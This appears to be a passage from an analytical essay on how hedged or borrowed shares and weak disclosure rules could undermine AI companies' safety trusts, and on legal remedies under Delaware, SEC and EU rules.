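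*Crown EMAK* shows that the size of the board matters too. Crown, an investor on the other side of the dispute, had a right to appoint two EMAK directors. It tried to change the bylaws to shrink the board to three, which would have given it a majority. The court struck down the change. A hostile shareholder majority could instead add seats to weaken a safety trust. If a board grew from seven to nine and shareholders filled both new seats, a trust with a right to appoint four directors would lose its majority. A charter is safer if it lets the trust appoint a majority of the board, whatever its size.

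### Who can sue over the mission?

Shareholders who sue a public benefit corporation's directors for balancing interests badly must own a minimum amount of stock, which for a listed company is at most $2 million worth. A hedged holder probably qualifies, because the Delaware Code bases the minimum on the number and value of the plaintiffs' shares and doesn't mention hedges.

Lee describes a 2005 case that supports this reading. Deephaven, a fund that was net short in a company called UnitedGlobalCom, asked to inspect the company's records as a shareholder. The judge allowed it, comparing the fund to someone with both a bank deposit and a loan, who still owns the deposit despite the loan. But the judge relied on the inspection law's requirement of a proper purpose as a safeguard, and remarked that voting was different.

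Other rules would stop some hedged plaintiffs. To sue on the company's behalf, a shareholder must have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision. As *Schreiber* explains, this prevents people from buying shares to sue over something that has already happened. A short seller who bought $2 million of Anthropic shares after a controversial release could not sue on the company's behalf over that release.

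OpenAI's threshold is much higher because the company is not listed. Plaintiffs need 2 percent of its shares, or about $25 billion of stock at November's reported valuation, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few very large investors could sue alone.

Nobody can bring this kind of lawsuit on behalf of the mission alone. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives Anthropic's public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the benefit. Someone injured by an unsafe model might have an ordinary claim for damages, but could not sue the directors for weighing profit too heavily.

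Even the trust may be unable to sue over the balance. Its single Class T share is far less than 2 percent of Anthropic's stock, and a share that never pays anything and does not trade is unlikely to have a market value of $2 million. The trust could replace directors instead, or look for shareholders willing to join it in suing. The OpenAI Foundation owns far more than 2 percent of the business, so it does not have this problem, but it would mostly be suing its own directors.

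### How the CSX ruling left swaps unsettled

A court or a company can respond to hedged votes only if it knows about them, and that depends mainly on federal law. Anyone who becomes the "beneficial owner" of more than 5 percent of a listed class of voting shares must file a public report. The SEC defines a beneficial owner as someone with power over how shares are voted or when they are sold, regardless of who gains or loses when the price moves.

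CSX argued that TCI had beneficially owned the shares its banks bought to hedge their swaps. TCI replied that the swaps paid only cash and gave it no right to vote or buy those shares. Judge Kaplan thought there were strong reasons to side with CSX, but he ruled on a narrower ground. The SEC's rules treat anyone who uses a contract to avoid disclosure, as part of a plan to evade the law, as a beneficial owner, and he found that TCI had done so. He also found that TCI and its ally 3G had been acting as a group by February 2007, ten months before they said so.

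Kaplan ordered the funds not to break the rules again. He would not cancel their votes, because earlier decisions of the appeal court allowed this only if shareholders still lacked the required information, and CSX's shareholders had it by then. A fund could therefore report many months late and still vote.

When the appeal court gave its full opinion in 2011, its judges could not agree about swaps. They sent the question of whether there was a group back to Kaplan, and one of them wrote separately that a cash-settled swap does not make its holder an owner of the shares unless there is some agreement about them. Congress had by then passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, under which a swap on a security creates beneficial ownership only to the extent that the SEC provides by rule.

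In 2022 the SEC proposed to count some cash-settled derivatives as ownership if the holder wanted to influence control of the company, but in October 2023 it dropped the proposal and issued guidance instead. Under the guidance, a derivative counts if it gives its holder power over voting or selling the shares, if the holder uses it in a plan to evade reporting, or if it carries a right to acquire the shares within 60 days. A right to acquire them later can also count if the holder wants control. An ordinary cash-settled swap meets none of these conditions, so an investor can still build a large hidden economic interest.

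### Which reports would show a hedged stake?

The 2023 changes did more to expose empty voters than hidden owners. An investor who wants to influence control must file Schedule 13D, the long form of the 5 percent report, within five business days, down from ten calendar days. The investor must describe any contracts relating to the company's shares, and the SEC made clear that these include cash-settled swaps. An investor who held 6 percent of Class A, had hedged all of it and wanted to change the board would have to disclose both the hedge and the aim.

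An investor who does not want to influence control of a company can usually file Schedule 13G, which is much shorter than Schedule 13D and does not require investors to disclose hedges. Voting alone does not disqualify an investor from using it. An investor who holds only 4.9 percent of the shares does not have to file either form.

The table compares the main federal rules.

| Report | Status | What it would show about a hedged Class A stake |
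|---|---|---|
| Schedule 13D, for active holders above 5% | New deadline in effect since February 2024 | The shares and the hedge |
| Schedule 13G, for passive holders above 5% | New deadlines in effect since September 2024 | The shares only |
| Form 13F, managers' quarterly holdings | Long established | The shares and any listed puts, but no short sales or swaps |
| Form SHO, managers' short positions | Adopted in 2023, postponed to 2028 | Only a total for the whole company |
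| Share-loan reports under Rule 10c-1a | Adopted in 2023, postponed to 2028 | Loans of shares, without borrowers' names |
| Large swap positions under Rule 10B-1 | Proposed in 2021, withdrawn in June 2025 | The swap, its holder and related shares |
| Form N-PX, funds' votes | Expanded form in use since 2024 | How many shares a fund had lent and not recalled |

In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the SEC had failed to consider the combined economic effect of its rules on short positions and share loans. The court sent both rules back to the SEC without striking them down. In December 2025 the SEC postponed the first short-position reports to early 2028 and the first share-loan reports to September 2028.

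Neither rule would have exposed an individual empty voter. Managers use Form SHO to report short positions of at least $10 million, or 2.5 percent of a company's shares, and the SEC would publish only the combined figure. SEC staff could see who held each short position, but Anthropic and its shareholders could not.

The withdrawn proposal on swaps would have revealed the most. It would have required investors to publicly report very large positions, generally by the next business day, along with their holdings of the underlying shares. A fund that hedged $42 billion of Class A with swaps would have been far above the reporting threshold of a few hundred million dollars. Investment firms objected that rivals would copy their trades or trade against them.

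American regulators have recently made short selling easier as well. On 23 November 2026 the SEC temporarily stopped requiring brokers to locate shares they could borrow before making a short sale outside normal trading hours. Sidley's *SEC Issues Order Eliminating Regulation SHO “Locate” Requirement for Short Sales* (2026) calls this "very surprising", because the requirement had stood for two decades and the SEC invited no comments. The order lets a fund begin hedging at night without first finding a lender, but the supply of hedges is still limited because a short seller has to deliver the shares when the trade settles.

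### The European comparison

European Union rules would have exposed TCI's position much earlier. The Transparency Directive counts cash-settled derivatives along with shares toward its 5 percent reporting threshold, so TCI would have had to report its swaps on 14 percent of CSX. The directive also requires member states to let authorities suspend the votes of investors who commit serious breaches. German law is a far stronger deterrent than the order against TCI, because a holder who fails to report loses the votes until they report, and for a further six months if the failure was deliberate or grossly negligent.

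A separate EU regulation covers short positions. An investor must tell a regulator if its shares, short sales and derivatives add up to a net short position of at least 0.1 percent of a company's share capital. At 0.5 percent, the public learns the investor's name. Britain had a similar system, but in January 2025 it made regulations to replace the published names with the total of net short positions in each company.

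Europe's rules work best against the most dangerous empty voters, those who gain when the company loses value. They miss investors whose hedge exactly matches their shares. A fund with 5 percent of a European company's votes and a matching short position would report the votes but not the hedge, because its net short position would be zero. If it shorted another 0.6 percent, it would have to identify itself publicly. An American version that required investors to report the hedge alongside the votes would close this gap.

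### Would fuller disclosure be enough?

Hu and Black proposed a single system in which large shareholders would report their votes and economic interest together, including derivatives and share loans. They added that Britain's 2005 rules for takeover bids had not burdened investors much. In October 2007, 14 of London's largest hedge funds themselves asked European regulators to require disclosure of derivatives.

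For Anthropic, the most useful report would show a holder's position on the record date and arrive several days before the meeting. A reporting threshold of 1 or 2 percent of Class A would include funds that matter in a deadlock, but it would still cover only very large positions, because 1 percent of the class costs about $8.5 billion.

Disclosure mainly costs investors who have done nothing wrong. A fund that spends months researching a company loses some of its profit if others can see and copy its position. Disclosure also doesn't change who holds the votes. It can still help, as it did at TELUS, where shareholders knew about Mason's hedge when they voted. It would help less against a fund with enough shares to block a Class A vote by itself.

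Related interests are the hardest to report because their effect varies from vote to vote. A sensible rule would require large voters to name their major holdings in suppliers and rivals, but not to calculate a single net figure.

Disclosure of lent shares might encourage institutions to recall them and vote. Recalling shares usually costs little. If the lending fee were 0.2 percent a year, a pension fund with 10 million Anthropic shares worth $110 each would give up about $6,000 by recalling them for a day. At a fee of 10 percent, it would give up about $300,000. A borrower cannot vote recalled shares, so this is one of the few remedies that work without identifying anyone's motives.

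### Votes only for holders with a stake

A company could go further and refuse to count hedged votes. Hu and Black suggest letting companies adopt charter amendments that limit empty voting, under which large shareholders would attest that they are not empty voters. One simple formula would be:

Votes counted = the smaller of shares held and net economic interest, but never less than zero

The fund that collared 5 percent of Class A in an earlier example would have about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's general vote instead of 2.5 percent. A net short fund would have no vote.

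Delaware would probably allow this. Its courts have accepted charters that give different holders different numbers of votes per share, such as Bumble's. Faegre Drinker cites a 1977 decision that upheld a railroad company's charter giving one vote for each of a holder's first 50 shares and one for every 20 shares after that. A holder of 1,050 shares would therefore have 100 votes. Many American companies already count only "net long" shares when deciding who may call a special meeting, so the calculation is practical.

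The main objection is that the rule could entrench insiders. Because Class A's share of the general vote is fixed, votes that a hedged fund lost would pass to other Class A holders, including the founders. The rule would be fair only if it applied to the founders' shares too. Anthropic would also need an independent person to judge disputes, since its managers would be tempted to treat their critics' hedges more strictly than their friends'.

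Investors would look for ways around the rule. A fund could cancel its hedge on the record date and restore it the next day, so the attestation should cover the whole period up to the meeting. The fund could also hedge with Amazon's shares instead, which would reduce its risk less precisely but might fall outside the definition. At Anthropic, the rule makes most sense for deadlocks and class votes. Applying it to routine elections would create work for shareholders whose votes cannot change the result.

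### Minimum holding periods

Requiring voters to have owned their shares for a minimum time would stop record date capture. Delaware also permits this. In 1996 its Supreme Court upheld a plan at Cincinnati Milacron, a machine tool maker, that gave new buyers one vote per share, rising to ten once they had held the shares for three years.

A holding period does not stop an investor who buys shares, hedges them and waits. It also gives extra weight to founders and early employees. Under a three-year rule, nobody who bought Anthropic shares in the public offering would have full votes until November 2029. A six-month rule would still make borrowing shares for their votes slow and expensive, and would exclude far fewer ordinary investors.

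It would also be hard to prove how long each investor had owned each share, because most Americans' shares are registered in the name of a central depository, which holds them for brokers, who hold them for customers. This chain can already cause votes to be lost. At EMAK, the official vote counter rejected about a million votes because nobody had obtained one form from the depository. Companies with holding periods often ask shareholders to register directly or certify the dates themselves, and small investors are the least likely to do either.

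### Hedging rules for founders and trustees

Federal law already restricts hedging by a listed company's directors, its senior executives and anyone who owns more than 10 percent of a class of its voting shares. They must normally report trades in the company's shares and derivatives within two business days. They also cannot sell short more shares than they own, so they may hedge their whole stake but not take a position that gains overall when the share price falls.

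These rules might not cover a founder who is neither a director nor a senior executive. They might not cover the trustees either, since the trust's only share is not part of a listed class. Insider trading law would still apply to a trustee who traded on confidential information, but it would not require trustees to report their holdings.

*Crown EMAK* shows why a ban on transferring shares should also cover their economic risk. Boutros had signed two agreements about different blocks of shares. One prohibited him from selling, transferring or pledging the shares, and Kurz thought he could contract around it. The other also prohibited any deal to "transfer the economic risk of ownership". The Supreme Court ruled against Kurz even under the first agreement, but only because he had bought both the whole economic interest and the votes. A founder who signs a collar and keeps the votes might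 not breach an ordinary ban on transfers. The second agreement's wording would cover a collar much more clearly.

Anthropic could use that wording in the founders' agreement and count only unhedged shares towards the 2 percent minimum. It should also limit pledges, because the Delaware Code normally lets shareholders keep voting shares they have pledged. A complete ban on hedging would stop founders from spreading their risk and might push them to sell, which would also reduce their stake. The simplest compromise is to let founders hedge shares above a fixed minimum and require them to disclose those hedges publicly.

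Trustees need a broader rule than a ban on owning Anthropic stock. Each year they could disclose, in broad value ranges, their other investments and any large gifts to nonprofits they run, much as senior American officials disclose their finances. They could also abstain from decisions that affect those interests. Some good candidates would refuse to serve on those terms, but the terms are modest given the power trustees hold.

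### Publishing and protecting a safety body's terms

Outsiders can judge a trust only if they can read its rules. Delaware already lets shareholders inspect agreements that place shares in a voting trust, but it is unclear whether this right covers a trust like Anthropic's, which received a newly created share from the company. The public has no such right. Anthropic filed its trust agreement with its public offering, but the contract behind the OpenAI safety committee's powers remains private, so publication would now add more at OpenAI. Publishing the contract would have little downside, provided OpenAI could withhold security details. Readers would still have to persuade somebody with power to act.

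A stronger safeguard would require the safety body's consent to any change in its rights. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the trust lacks this protection now. The consent requirement would also have to cover mergers and changes to the board's size or the stated public benefit, because each is a way around a veto that applies only to the special share.

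The objection to an absolute veto is that nobody could remove a bad trust. Ben & Jerry's shows how long a dispute with a self-appointed board can last, and a trust that misused its position would have a strong incentive to refuse consent. A delay might work better. The founders and employees could keep their override, but they would have to announce it publicly and wait six months, during which the trustees could publish their objections. That would prevent a sudden change during a crisis but still allow a failed trust to be corrected. Six months might be too long in a real emergency, so a court could have the power to shorten the wait.

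Anthropic could also remove the main way that hedged votes can affect ordinary elections. When the founders deadlock, their votes now copy those of Class A. Delaware has a rule for people who own shares jointly and split evenly: they can divide the votes, or a court can appoint another person to break the tie. The rule does not apply to a company that owns a share alone, but the founders could agree by contract to use a tie-breaker too, and name an independent person in advance. People might lobby the tie-breaker, but a hedge fund couldn't buy or borrow the tie-breaker's vote, and Anthropic could choose someone for their judgment about safety.

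### An outside enforcer

The last proposal is to let somebody without a financial interest enforce the safety rules. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware partly fill this role because the Foundation is a charity. Public accounts of the design of Anthropic's trust describe no equivalent. The trust agreement could give an attorney general, a university or an independent nonprofit the right to sue the trustees or the company.

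An enforcer would need information and money for lawyers, and litigation could delay decisions in an industry where models change every few months. An elected official might use the power for unrelated political purposes, or neglect it when the company was popular. A private enforcer, like the trust itself, would need someone to oversee it.

These dangers are smaller if the enforcer can sue only over procedure. A judge can readily decide whether the trust filled its vacant seats, whether a trustee hid a conflict of interest or whether an override followed the agreed steps, but is much less able to decide whether a new model was safe enough to release. This limit would leave careless decisions uncorrected, but it would protect the special votes from people who tried to take them by breaking the rules.

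Delaware's reporting rules could give an enforcer evidence. The Delaware Code requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit, including facts measured against standards that the board has chosen. The company's charter can also require it to report yearly, publish the reports and use an outside standard. If a developer adopted all three requirements, it would be easier to notice if its directors had stopped taking the mission seriously, though most people who noticed would still have no right to sue.
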